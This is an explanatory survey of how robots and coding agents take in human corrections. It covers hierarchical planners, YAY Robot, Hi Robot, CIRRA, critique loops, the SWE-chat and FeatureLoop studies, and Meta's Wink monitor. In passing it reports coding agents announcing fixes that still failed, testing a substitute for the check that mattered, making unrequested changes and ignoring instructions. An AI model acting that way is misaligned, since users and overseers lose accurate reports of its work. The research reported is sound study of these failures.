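The formula for the delay in responding to camera images also works for sentences. NVIDIA's GR00T takes 80 milliseconds to produce a chunk of 16 actions. If the robot carries out 20 actions a second, each action takes 50 milliseconds. A sentence waits for half a chunk on average, so the average delay is 80 + 8 × 50 = 480 milliseconds. A sentence that just misses an update waits almost 0.9 seconds. During the average delay, an arm moving at 20 centimetres a second travels about 10 centimetres, which could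 carry a cup well past where the user wanted it.

A half-second delay is tolerable for "move further left", since saying the words takes about as long. It is much less acceptable for "stop", so a designer should probably connect that command directly to the motor controller.

A robot can also replan after carrying out only the first part of each chunk. Jeong and colleagues' simulated robot replanned after five actions and their real one after eight. With GR00T's timings, replanning after five would reduce the average delay to about 205 milliseconds, but the large model would have to run three times as often.

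Ji, Zhou and colleagues' own system, VLA-Feedback, makes the robot respond faster within a chunk. GR00T builds each chunk by refining random numbers in several steps. VLA-Feedback uses a small network for the last step and runs it separately for each action, just before the robot moves, with the newest camera image. Average success rose from 27.5 to 85 per cent on three simulated tasks with moving targets, and from 51 to 73 per cent on three tasks with a real arm, two of which had moving targets.

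The small network receives no language, however, so a new sentence still has to wait for the large model. The table compares the average delays, again at 20 actions a second. (OpenVLA is an older VLA that outputs one action at a time.)

| System | New camera image | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 185 ms | 185 ms |
| GR00T | 480 ms | 480 ms |
| VLA-Feedback | 27 ms | 479 ms |

Giving the small network the user's sentence as well might speed up corrections like "a bit to the left". It probably wouldn't help with "no, the other cup", because a single refinement step may not fix a chunk that was far from right, as Ji, Zhou and colleagues note. For that correction, the robot would do better to abandon the chunk and call the large model as soon as the user has spoken, which would take GR00T about 80 milliseconds.

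## Changing a robot's plan or next step

With a correction like "no, the other cup", the user asks for a different step. Many recent robots handle such corrections with two levels of control. A high-level model takes in the scene and generates the next step in words, such as "pick up the blue cup". A low-level policy turns those words and the current camera images into movement. RT-H has a similar split, but most of the phrases in these systems name a whole step instead of a single motion.

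The high level computes ℓ̂ = π_high(o, ℓ) and the low level computes a = π_low(o, ℓ̂), where o is what the robot observes, ℓ is everything the user has asked for, ℓ̂ is the next step in words, and a is the movement. A correction that replaces ℓ̂ changes the current step but not the request. A correction added to ℓ can also reorder later steps or attach a condition to them, such as clearing a plate only if its owner has finished eating.

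*The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) describes the language in robot training data as much narrower and more repetitive than ordinary speech. Two levels are useful because the high level can translate a remark such as "I'm still using that" into a command the low level was trained on.

### Comments in the planner's prompt

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) was an early version that used an ordinary language model as the planner. The model wrote one step at a time, choosing from skills the robot already had. After each step, the system added a line of feedback to the model's prompt, such as whether the step had worked, which objects were in view or what a person had just said. The model needed no further training to use this feedback.

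In one demonstration, a person changed the goal halfway through a task and later said "finish the previous task". The planner switched correctly both times. When someone said "please stop", it chose the action "done", although it had no instruction to treat the words that way. That action ends the plan, but the planner chooses actions only between steps, so saying "please stop" presumably wouldn't stop an arm in mid-movement.

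Huang and colleagues give no success rate for these conversations and say that such abilities were inconsistent. They measured the effect of progress reports instead. For a robot in an office kitchen, reports on whether steps had succeeded and which objects were visible raised the success rate from 31 to 60 per cent, in tests that included sabotage. The planner sometimes ignored the reports and proposed steps with objects that weren't there.

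### Speaking over the high-level policy

In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a high-level policy for their two-armed system, YAY Robot, on the robot's own tasks instead of using a general language model. Every four seconds, about the length of one skill, the policy uses a short history of camera images to pick a command from those in its training data.

To intervene, the user says "stop" (or "pardon") and then gives the correction, which temporarily overrides the high-level policy:

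- π(a | o) = π_L(a | o, l_user) if the user has intervened
- π(a | o) = π_L(a | o, l_H) otherwise

Here π_L is the low-level policy, l_user is the user's sentence and l_H is the high-level policy's command. The low-level policy receives the user's words directly, so a correction works only if that policy has learned to respond to similar ones.

The robot also learns from these corrections:

1. The system saves each correction with the camera images from that moment and the two seconds before it, because people take time to react.
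2. The researchers add these examples to the original training data.
3. They fine-tune the high-level policy to give the same command in similar situations. The low-level policy stays frozen.
4. The robot tries the task again, people correct it again, and the cycle repeats.

The extra data takes little work to collect because nobody has to demonstrate a movement during these rounds. After two or three rounds, the number of corrections was 4 to 11 per cent of the number of skill segments in the original data. The original data took a lot of work to collect, with 1,170 remote-controlled demonstrations for one task alone.

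Shi, Hu and colleagues tested a robot on three tasks: packing a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small ziploc bag, scooping three ingredients into a bag of trail mix, and scrubbing twelve gummy sweets off a plate. For each task, the table shows the starting result at the last stage and the range of gains across all stages, in percentage points.

| Task | Before any corrections | Gain while a person corrects | Gain after fine-tuning, with no person |
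|---|---|---|---|
| Bag packing | 0% with all three items | 25–50 | 20–45 |
| Trail mix | 20% with all three ingredients | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Plate cleaning | 60% of sweets removed | 15–25 | 15–25 |

The paper reports that fine-tuning raised success by 20 per cent, though the results by stage suggest this means percentage points. Each test had 20 trials, so a 15-point gain is only three more successes, but the gains are consistent across the tasks.

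After fine-tuning, the robot began to correct itself. Its high-level policy issued instructions to open the gripper wider before trying a grasp again, and to "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag. The original demonstrations had included corrections like these, but the policy had rarely chosen them.

Even with a person choosing the commands, the robot still failed often and did only slightly better than the fine-tuned version. Because a person who picks the right command each time is close to an ideal high-level policy, Shi, Hu and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from the low-level policy. They had already worked to expand its vocabulary by recording demonstrations of each correction that an operator watching the robot wished they could give, such as adjusting the gripper slightly. The bag task ended up with 1,054 different commands.

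The operators had no background in robotics research, which is encouraging for home use. But they had recorded the demonstrations, so they probably knew which phrases the robot would respond to.

The high-level policy also receives only images, not the user's request. If a user says "leave the sponge out today", the policy's input contains no record of this exception once the override ends. Fine-tuning could teach it to leave sponges out, but then it would do so for everyone.

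### Is the plan wrong, or the skill?

A user can see that a robot is making a mistake without knowing whether the error is in its plan or in a skill. Zha and colleagues describe a one-armed robot that has to put scissors in a closed drawer but reaches for the scissors first. "You should open the drawer first" corrects its plan. If the robot then misses the drawer handle, "Move a little bit to the right" corrects its skill.

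DROC uses GPT-4 to classify each correction as a plan correction or a skill correction. For a plan correction, GPT-4 writes a new plan based on the correction, the current step and the original plan. For a skill correction, GPT-4 first identifies what history the correction depends on. "Keep going" depends on the last movement, "Now you can continue" refers back to the original action, and "Move right a little bit" needs no history. DROC retrieves only the relevant history, because the full log tends to obscure it, and GPT-4 then writes new movement code.

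DROC also uses the object to interpret vague wording. While the robot is opening a drawer, "forward a bit" means towards the drawer, and the object's size determines how far "a bit" is.

Once a step or plan is complete, GPT-4 writes down what could be useful later, such as a limit on the robot ("can only grasp one thing at a time"), a preference for milk over Coke, or how far to pull a drawer. When a new task arrives, GPT-4 looks for stored tasks with a similar meaning, and an image comparison then finds the most similar object. The image comparison is needed because two drawers can have the same name but different handles.

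On five tabletop skills, DROC needed less than half as many corrections as Code-as-Policies in the first round, and few or none after two rounds. To test plan corrections, Zha and colleagues taught the robot one task and then gave it a related one, with three trials for each of seven scenarios. The table shows the average number of corrections on the second task for DROC and for a version that reused saved plans without extracting knowledge from them.

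| What the robot had to carry over | DROC | Saved plans only |
|---|---|---|
| User preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
| What is feasible | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| Facts about the scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

These are small tests, and three of the researchers gave the corrections for the skill tasks themselves, so ordinary users may need more attempts. Some of the stored knowledge also has a short life. One entry recorded that the white shelf was full, which stops being true when somebody takes a book. (Software agents with lasting memory have the same problem.)

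### Giving the high level the user's words

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) gave the high-level model the user's request as well as the camera images. The system, from Physical Intelligence, uses the company's VLA, π0, as the low-level model. The high-level model chooses a new command every second, or immediately if the user speaks, and can also reply aloud. After an interruption such as "leave it alone", the user can tell the robot to go back to its earlier instruction.

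The high-level model needed many examples of people interrupting robots, so the researchers generated them from demonstrations. They divided the demonstrations into skills of one to three seconds, such as "pick up the lettuce". They then used a larger vision-language model to generate, from the images for each skill, a remark that could have prompted it, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The high-level model learned to predict the skill from the remark. Without this training data, it ignored remarks like "this is not trash" and put forbidden ingredients in sandwiches.

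The tests covered clearing a table, making a sandwich and fetching groceries. Some requests contained a restriction, such as clearing only the yellowish things, and some users interrupted with "leave the rest" or asked for an extra item. An evaluator who didn't know which system was running judged whether each high-level command fitted the request and the scene. Hi Robot's accuracy was on average more than 40 per cent higher than that of GPT-4o, which directed the same low-level policy. GPT-4o often lost the context once the robot started handling objects, and at one point told the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle". π0 on its own didn't react to interruptions.

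These scores combine first requests with interruptions, so they don't show how often an interruption alone had the right effect. They are also difficult to compare with other systems' scores. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, notes that there is no standard measure of how quickly or well two-armed robots respond to corrections.

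When a human expert chose the commands, Hi Robot's low-level policy carried them out almost flawlessly. In the equivalent test of YAY Robot, the low-level policy was the main weakness. The tasks were different, but the results suggest that choosing the next step becomes the harder problem when the low-level policy is stronger.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) presents an April 2026 model from Physical Intelligence that can also learn a task from spoken coaching. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the model completed only part of the task, but it did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several such sessions, the company used the instructions to fine-tune a high-level policy that could give them in the person's place, much as YAY Robot does.

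### "That one isn't trash"

Suppose a robot clearing a table has just picked up a folded receipt, and the user says "that one isn't trash". The table shows an invented plan and a sensible way to revise it.

| Step | When the user speaks | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plate in the dish tub | Finished | No change |
| Put the receipt in the bin | Receipt in the gripper | Put it back on the table |
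| Put the paper cup in the bin | Not started | No change |
| Put a second receipt in the bin | Not started | Ask first |
| Wipe the table | Not started | Keep the receipt dry |

Physical Intelligence explains how Hi Robot handles almost the same sentence. The system takes "that" to mean the object the robot is handling, and infers that the object should go somewhere other than the trash. The sentence doesn't specify where. In one published run, the robot put a bowl back down, which is a good default because the user can easily move it again.

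The correction cancels one step and adds a condition to another. It doesn't change the goal of clearing the table or the rule that used paper cups are trash. It is harder to decide whether to keep the second receipt. "That one" suggests the user means only one, but someone saving receipts for an expenses claim would want both. Examining the receipt more closely won't help, because what counts as trash depends on the owner, as *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) points out.

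The robot also has to keep following the correction when it chooses its next step. Once the receipt is back on the table, it looks like trash again. YAY Robot's high-level policy takes only images as input, so the robot might pick the receipt up again a few seconds later. Hi Robot can avoid this if the correction stays in its prompt, but it could make the same mistake if it returned to the original request without the exception.

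Users' corrections can be wrong. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) presents GAVA, which treats a correction as a claim to check before the planner acts on it. Checking makes sense for "that cup is empty", which the robot can verify. It makes less sense when a user wants to keep a receipt, because the user's wish decides whether to keep it.

### How much of the plan to rewrite

The simplest way to apply a correction is to have the high-level model write a new plan. In *ExpressMM* (2026), for example, the new sequence of actions replaces the remaining actions in the old one. In the receipt example, this would work if the model copied the other steps accurately, but it could leave out wiping the table.

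*CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) prevents such losses by keeping the existing plan and inserting new steps into it. Suppose a robot is going to the kitchen to put a cup in the dishwasher and start the machine, and the user adds "put this bowl in too". CIRRA finds the part of the plan that takes place in the kitchen and lists every position where the new step could go. A language model checks for conflicts and scores the positions, so the bowl should go in before the machine starts. If the action or its location is unclear, CIRRA asks the user first.

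Each step also has a label that controls when a new instruction can interrupt it. The robot can pause some steps immediately, must bring others to a safe point first, and must finish the rest.

Zhang and colleagues tested CIRRA on 120 written household scenarios that each stop when a new instruction arrives. CIRRA made the right decision in 74.2 per cent of them, 30 points more than the best replanning method. A baseline labelled "LLM-direct" came closer, at 59.2 per cent. On a real humanoid robot, CIRRA interrupted ongoing skills at the correct moment in every trial.

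Keeping every existing step is a good rule when a correction adds to the plan, but a correction like "that one isn't trash" requires the robot to cancel a step, which it can't do by only inserting new ones.

### When the robot has already started

A robot can be given the correct next step in words and still carry on with the old one. *DeRail* (2026) tests what happens when the instruction changes during a movement. Performance dropped, and the robot often drifted towards or completed a task nobody had asked for. In many cases, the policies kept moving even when the new instruction was "remain still".

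*RoboThink* (2026) has the robot reverse its movements before it starts the corrected task. After the robot had carried out three chunks of the wrong task, one policy completed the corrected task in 7 per cent of attempts without reversing and 91 per cent with it. A second policy reached 100 per cent with reversing. Reversing returns the robot to a position from which its policy has learned to do the new task.

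Timing matters as well. When the robot started reversing only after the supervising agent reported that it was off task, the success rates were 56 and 76 per cent. Reversing can't fix every mistake. It works while the receipt is still in the gripper, but not after the receipt has landed in wet coffee grounds.

### Corrections from a supervising model

A second model can issue corrections in place of a person. In *CoachSI* (2026), a vision-language model acts as a coach, using camera images to choose the next instruction from a list of steps. When a run succeeds, the system replaces the coach's instructions in the record with the original task and trains the robot on the result, so the robot learns to do the whole task without a coach. Unlike YAY Robot, which fine-tunes the policy that chooses the instructions, CoachSI fine-tunes the policy that moves the robot.

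*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* presents A²-MEAS, a November 2026 system whose low-level policy has a separate correction branch. The branch is normally off, but a supervising model called MetaBrain monitors progress and turns the branch on when something goes wrong.

For example, a robot making coffee has to rest a filter's support ring on the rim of a cup, but one edge slips inside. Telling the robot to try again doesn't help much, because it may push down and wedge the ring. A²-MEAS responds in four steps:

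1. The system pauses the robot, and MetaBrain reviews the images and the movements so far. Other models locate the filter and cup and check whether the ring has support.
2. MetaBrain writes a correction, such as to lift the ring, line it up with the opening and lower it again.
3. A network combines this sentence with the positions of the objects, the recent movements and the action the policy would have taken by itself. The result is a list of numbers called a correction code.
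4. A small added network, the adapter, uses the code to alter the policy's internal calculations, which changes the movement. The policy's weights and the overall task stay the same.

YAY Robot passes a correction to the low-level policy only as words. Here the policy also receives evidence about what failed and where, so "lift the ring" can lead to a different movement from the first attempt.

On 100 simulated household tasks, the full system raised complete success modestly, from 40.6 to 45.4 per cent. Trials on a real robot used a lighter adapter that relied on the robot's recent history, and the gains were much larger. After failures at two filter-handling steps, the robot recovered in 94 and 82 of 100 trials with this adapter, compared with 14 and 8 when the same policy simply tried again. These trials show that a failed movement needs more than a retry, but the evidence for the full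 correction branch comes from the simulated tasks.

A supervising model can also issue a correction when nothing is wrong. *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) reports cases in which the correcting model triggered replanning although the robot had already reached the right position. To avoid such mistakes, A²-MEAS separates evidence of a fault from missing evidence. For example, if the robot's hand hides the ring, MetaBrain requests another view before it issues a correction.

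## Critique and revision in software agents

A robot can't undo dropping a receipt into wet coffee grounds, but a coding agent can usually edit its code and run it again. Many corrections to software agents are therefore critiques, which leave the repair to the agent. The agent deals with them in a loop:

1. The agent makes an attempt, such as writing a function.
2. A person, a tool or a model points out what is wrong with it.
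3. The agent revises its work.
4. Someone or something checks the result. If it fails, the failure becomes the next critique.

The loop ends when the work passes the check, or when the person gives up.

### A vague and a specific critique of one bug

Suppose an agent has written code for a monthly sales report. The March report counts orders from 00:00 on 1 March until just before 00:00 on 31 March, so it leaves out the whole last day. (The example is invented.)

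If the user writes "The March report is wrong", the agent has to guess what error the user saw. It might look at the currency conversion, the time zone or the layout, and might change something that was already right.

Or the user could write, "The March report leaves out 31 March. An order from 14:20 that day should be in it." This points the agent to the part of the code to look at and gives it a case to run. It is still a critique, because the user hasn't said how to change the code.

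A specific critique shortens the search but doesn't guarantee a good repair. The table shows four changes the agent might make.

| Repair | Counts the 14:20 order | Leaves out an order at 00:00 on 1 April | Weekly report still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count orders up to and including 00:00 on 31 March | No | Yes | Yes |
| Count orders up to and including 00:00 on 1 April | Yes | No | Yes |
| Add a day in the date function that all reports share | Yes | Yes | No |
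| Count orders before 00:00 on 1 April | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first repair fails on the user's example, so the mistake is immediately visible. The second and third repairs both pass it, so the complaint goes away, but each adds a new error. The weekly report already added a day, so the third repair makes it cover eight days. The user may not notice until somebody reads that report.

### People, tools and the model itself

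People are the best source of critiques about what they wanted. The user in the example might remember a large order on 31 March and notice that it is missing. But people are slow, and they can only critique what they look at.

Tools such as test suites and compilers are fast and return the same result every time, but they cover only what somebody thought to check. If no test includes an order on the last day of a month, a report that mishandles such orders can still pass.

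A model can also criticise its own work without needing a person or a test. Two systems from 2023 made this approach popular. In Self-Refine (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues), a model writes an answer, comments on it and uses the comments to revise it. In Reflexion (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues), a model writes a note about what went wrong in one attempt and reads it before the next. The note can draw on an outside result, such as a failed test. Neither system changes the model's weights, unlike training on critiques.

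Doubts followed within the year. As Gumaan (2026) notes in *Feedback That Backfires*, Jie Huang and colleagues and Valmeekam and colleagues both argued in 2023 that models can't reliably correct themselves without an outside signal. The sales report example illustrates a possible reason. If the model wrongly assumes that a range ending on 31 March includes that day, it will probably make the same assumption when it rereads the code. It could also introduce an error by changing something that was right.

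Self-critique can still help when the mistake is easy to see on a second reading, such as a missing paragraph. An agent that runs its code and reads the output also gets new information, even if no person is involved. So who writes the critique matters less than whether it contains information the model didn't already have.

### How people criticise coding agents

SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection of real coding sessions, shows what people's critiques look like in practice. The first version came out in April 2026, and the figures here are from the larger September version. Its 589 users had installed a logging tool from Entire.io, which records each session and links it to the code the developer finally saved. These links show that developers kept about 59 per cent of the agents' code.

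A language model sorted the sessions by how the user behaved:

- Expert nitpickers keep the same goal and correct details of how the agent carries it out.
- Vague requesters give a broad instruction and leave most decisions to the agent.
- Mind changers alter the goal partway through.

Expert nitpickers were the most common type, accounting for 36.7 per cent of sessions even when the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the saved code. Mind changers accounted for only 4.6 per cent of those sessions and 8 per cent of the others. Most benchmarks, by contrast, give the agent complete instructions at the start and no corrections afterwards.

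When users pushed back after an agent's turn, they did one of three things. Some redirected the agent or supplied a missing fact, such as a data field it had overlooked. Some rejected the work and asked the agent to undo it. Others reported that the result didn't work. In one published example, the agent announced a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature, still broken. (Users also interrupted agents in the middle of a turn, which raises different problems.)

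The model that labelled these messages agreed with human judges on 79 of 100 when the only labels were pushback and not pushback, so the finding that users push back in nearly half of all turns is approximate.

Most sessions ended reasonably well, though by a lenient standard. A language model scored each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5 per cent received at least 50. Two people who rated 100 sessions gave 88 of them at least 50. The scoring guide allows a score in the fifties or sixties even when a significant part of the work is unfinished or has a known defect.

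The data also leave out sessions whose results the developer threw away entirely, since the tool saves a log only when the developer saves code. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average score of 73.2 would drop to 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and each deserved a zero.

Corrections achieved little in some of the worst sessions. In one that scored 10, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's repeated corrections. It never checked whether the setting controlled what the user was describing.

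Users seem to criticise mainly what they can see, such as a misplaced button, rather than hidden flaws, such as a missing check on what a visitor types into a form. They pushed back in 74 per cent of messages about user-interface work, one of the two highest rates for any topic. Overall, users pushed back about as often when the agent had written nearly all the code as when they had written some of it themselves. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines when the agent had written nearly all the code, compared with 0.15 when users had written some of it.

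### Why passing the latest request is the wrong test

In the sales example, two of the repairs satisfied the user's critique but broke something else. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks in real software projects. In each task, the agent develops one feature over two to eight stages, working on the same code throughout.

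One task extends Excalidraw, a drawing program. The user first asks for a menu for extending a diagram from a selected shape. Next, the menu should create a second shape joined to the first by an arrow, and then the arrow should follow when someone drags either shape. If the arrow follows the shapes but the menu no longer creates them, the agent has met the latest request but the feature is useless. Later stages add shape conversion, blur effects and clipping.

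FeatureLoop therefore checks everything the user has asked for so far:

C_i(W) = b(W) · Π Z_g(W), for every requirement g in Q_i

- W is the current code.
- Q_i is the set of all requirements introduced up to stage i.
- Z_g(W) is 1 if the code meets requirement g and 0 if it doesn't.
- b(W) is 1 if everything that worked before the task began still works, and 0 otherwise.

Π multiplies the values, so a single zero makes the product zero. Testing only the latest request would check just one of the Z values.

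Olausson and colleagues had found that repairs depend on the quality of the feedback, so Feng, Wu and colleagues had one model write the critiques for every agent. That model received the results of failed checks and described up to two problems as a user would see them, without revealing the tests. An agent could make two revisions at each stage before the next request arrived. The table pools results for 12 recent models.

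| What the researchers counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Newly requested behaviour worked at the first response | 717 of 927 | 77.3% |
| After such a success, another stated requirement was still unmet | 76 of 717 | 10.6% |
| A failed stage became fully correct within two revisions | 113 of 733 | 15.4% |
| A failed requirement worked within two revisions | 91 of 455 | 20.0% |
| After such a repair, another stated requirement was still unmet | 19 of 91 | 20.9% |
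| A requirement that had worked failed at a later check | 73 of 642 | 11.4% |

(The first two rows cover only requests that depended on something the user hadn't mentioned before.)

Agents were much better at adding something new than at repairing a failure. Repeating the critique helped little. Of the 113 stages the agents repaired, 95 were correct after the first revision and the other 18 after the second.

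The 15.4 per cent figure is lower than the chance of fixing a typical bug, for three reasons. First, the critiques described at most two problems at a time, so an agent might never be told about a third. Second, an unrepaired fault stayed in the code and could make every later stage fail too. The 733 failed stages came from no more than 363 runs, about 100 of which ended in complete success. Third, almost half of the failed stages came from nine TypeScript tasks, where agents repaired only 4 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the rest. Even 26 per cent is a poor result for agents that had just received an accurate description of a fault.

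About 89 per cent of working requirements survived later changes, so if a feature had four such requirements and each survived independently, all four would survive only 62 per cent of the time. This is a rough guide because failures tend to occur together. When Grok 4.6 worked on a chat program, for example, it repaired the first stage and then introduced a runtime error in the second. The error remained through the last four stages while the agent kept adding features.

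Models with similar final scores reached them in different ways.

| Model | Tasks completed | Failed stages repaired | Working requirements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.1% | 12.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.5% | 8.5% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.5% | 24.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70.5% | 12.1% | 98.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 63.9% | 24.7% | 71.7% |
| Hy3 | 36.1% | 13.0% | 81.8% |

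GPT-6 Astra seldom recovered from a failed stage, but in this measure it preserved all 57 requirements that already worked. Grok 4.6 responded best to critiques but was also the most likely to break what it had already built. A user who tested only the latest request would not notice the broken earlier work.

Feng, Wu and colleagues also compared three ways of giving the instructions. Agents completed 40.3 per cent of tasks when they received every requirement at the start, 51.6 per cent when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1 per cent when critiques were also available. Some of the last gain must reflect ordinary variation between runs, because each condition used separate ones. In 119 cases, a model completed a task with critiques available and failed without them, but in 57 of those cases the successful run never received a critique. Variation between runs also produced 28 cases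 in which a model failed with critiques available and succeeded without them.

Many of the agents tested their own work but tested the wrong thing. In 75.3 per cent of failed runs, the agent either skipped the check that mattered or tested a substitute. One agent wrote a passing test for an internal function while the live service was still using the old code. The equivalent in the sales example would be testing the date calculation without opening the March report. A better check would produce the March report, look for the 14:20 order and then produce the weekly report as well.

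### When a correct critique doesn't help

Even an accurate critique may leave the answer unchanged. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang and colleagues tested models under nearly ideal conditions. One model attempted a problem, a second model with access to the right answer explained the mistake, and the first model tried again. After several rounds, models still failed some problems that the feedback should have let them solve. The researchers called this resistance feedback friction and found more of it where the model had been confident in its original answer. Telling the model which answers it had already got wrong helped, but didn't eliminate the friction.

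The harness of a tool-using agent normally leaves each failed tool call and its error message in the context window, on the assumption that a model which sees the error will try something else. Gumaan tested this assumption in August 2026 on six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and found that the record of a failure made them more likely to repeat the same call.

For each test, he took a correct call and introduced a mistake, such as a missing argument or a date in the wrong format. He then measured how likely the model was to write that faulty call before and after the context recorded the attempt:

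G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

Here C is the context before the attempt, a is the faulty call, o is the error message, and π gives the probability that the model writes a. G is positive if the record makes the model less likely to repeat the call.

G was negative for all six models. In a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and a calendar, it averaged −17.4 per call, or about −1 per token (a word or piece of a word). Each token of the faulty call therefore became roughly 2.8 times as likely. When the choice was limited to four candidate calls, the probability of the faulty one rose from 6 to 54 per cent. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it reproduced the faulty call exactly in 19 per cent of cases, compared with none before the failure.

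### Copying against meaning

A record of a failed call puts the text of the call into the context, where the model can copy it, and also shows that the call failed. Gumaan separated these two effects by adding a third version of the context, in which the tool acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. The change from no record to this neutral record measures copying, and the change from the neutral record to the real error message measures the effect of the message's meaning.

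For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model, the neutral record raised the log-probability of the faulty call by 11.67. Replacing the neutral reply with the error message raised it by another 2.24, to a total increase of 13.91. If the model had made good use of the error message, this replacement would have lowered the log-probability substantially.

Across all the models, copying accounted for 83 per cent of the effect. In a second set of tests, where the models had to repair short Python programs, the error messages steered them slightly away from the faulty code, but the tendency to copy was many times stronger.

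Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls made almost no difference, because it could still copy the failed call from the record. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common as with the standard record, because it restored the context that had led to the mistake.

Replacing the failed call with a short description worked much better, removing 76 per cent of the effect while keeping the useful information. For example, the description could be that an attempt to create a calendar event had failed because of a badly formatted argument. A harness can also block the exact text of a failed call, but the model may then write the same call slightly differently.

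The effect may not hold for the much larger models in commercial coding agents. In SmolLM2, the only family Gumaan tested at more than one size, the larger models showed a weaker effect, mainly because they copied less. A line fitted to all six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model can shift that figure to as low as 20 billion or as high as 79 billion. Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate.

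The set-up may also exaggerate the effect. The models hadn't chosen the faulty calls themselves, so most of these calls started with a very low probability and had plenty of room to rise. An agent that has just made its own mistake must have already assigned that call a fairly high probability.

### Automatic course correction at Meta

Large models do get stuck in loops, whether or not copying is the cause. Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, studied almost 43,000 recorded runs of a coding agent that Meta's developers use. Automatic classifiers found at least one kind of misbehaviour in 29.2 per cent of them:

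- The agent didn't follow instructions in 16 per cent of runs.
- It repeatedly failed to use a tool properly in 14 per cent.
- It made changes nobody had requested in 6.6 per cent.
- It got stuck in a loop in 5.2 per cent.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.5 instead of Sonnet 4.5, the agent didn't follow instructions in 13.2 per cent of runs, down from 18.7 per cent, but it looped in 3.6 per cent, up from 2.2 per cent.

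Wink is a second system that watches for these problems and writes critiques while the agent works. It operates in three steps:

1. Every few steps, a language model reads the record of the run so far, including the user's messages, and looks for the known kinds of misbehaviour. The agent keeps working in the meantime.
2. If the model finds a problem, it writes advice on what to do and what to avoid.
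3. The harness inserts this advice into the agent's context after its next action. The user doesn't see it.

In one run, a developer asked for a code review with a particular tool in its "thorough" mode. The agent started reading the code by hand instead. Wink pointed out the instruction, and the agent ran the tool.

A language model classified the agent as recovered in 90.9 per cent of runs where Wink intervened once, and in 79.1 per cent of runs where it intervened more than once. To count as recovered, the agent had to make progress over the next 15 steps without repeating the misbehaviour.

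These rates probably overstate Wink's effectiveness. Runs with only one intervention are largely ones where nothing else went wrong, so their recovery rate is high partly by definition. Some agents would also have recovered without help, and Nanda and colleagues saw cases where the advice arrived after the agent had already solved the problem.

Comparisons with and without the advice show smaller benefits. In one, the detector found misbehaviour in 18.6 per cent of its checks when Wink gave no advice and 15.1 per cent when it did. In another, half of the live traffic used Wink for 15 days. With Wink, 5.07 per cent of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29 per cent without it. Engineers had to step in 4.2 per cent less often per session, and the model processed 5.3 per cent less text. All of these differences were statistically significant. They are worth having for a company with thousands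 of developers, but a single user might not notice them.

The agent most often failed to recover because it ignored the advice, which happened in 37 per cent of the failed cases that the researchers examined. In another 22 per cent it stopped too early, and in 19 per cent a tool or the editor was broken, which no critique could have fixed. As a side effect, advice about straying from the user's instructions sometimes made the agent stop and ask the user how to proceed. Nanda and colleagues count the extra turn as a drawback, though a user might welcome the question if the agent was editing the wrong files.

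## Corrections attached to the wrong object, place or file

An agent may delete a file that its user wanted to keep. If the user says "keep the config file" and the folder holds two, the instruction is ambiguous, and asking which one the user means would resolve it. If the user gives the full filename and the agent deletes that file anyway, the instruction was clear, but the agent may have misgrounded it by connecting the words to the wrong thing or to nothing.

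The two faults need different repairs. With two identical bottles on the table, Sharma and colleagues' robot arm needed more information from the user. An agent that has misgrounded a clear sentence may show no sign of uncertainty, so it won't ask for clarification, and rephrasing the sentence may not help.

### When the scene gives the task away

A VLA learns from demonstrations, each with camera images, an instruction and the robot's movements. Suppose that every demonstration in a certain kitchen has the instruction "put the pan on the stove", and every one at a certain desk has "put the pen in the cup". The network can then predict the right movement from the images alone. In symbols,

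π(a | o, l) = π(a | o)

for everything in the training data, where o is the camera image, l is the instruction and a is the movement. Training gives the network no reason to use l, and it will score just as well without it in any test with the same pairings. The fault only becomes visible when somebody changes the instruction and leaves the scene alone, which is what a person does when they correct a robot.

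The Goal suite of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, is a test of this kind. Its ten tasks have the same objects in the same layout, so only the instruction distinguishes them. A robot that ignored the instruction and always did the same task would succeed 10 per cent of the time. In LIBERO's other suites, the objects or their positions also vary, so the camera image gives clues to the task.

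In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages and gave them to two 2025 VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, without changing the scenes. The table shows success rates, with the nine languages averaged. Poor translation explains little of the difference from English, because when they translated the instructions back into English, the models' predictions matched those for the original instructions in at least 98 per cent of cases.

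| Suite | What differs between tasks | OpenVLA-OFT, English | OpenVLA-OFT, translated | π0.5, English | π0.5, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The objects | 98.4% | 86.9% | 98.8% | 72.5% |
| Long | Objects, layout and goal | 94.5% | 75.6% | 93.4% | 73.0% |
| Spatial | The layout | 97.6% | 57.5% | 97.8% | 70.6% |
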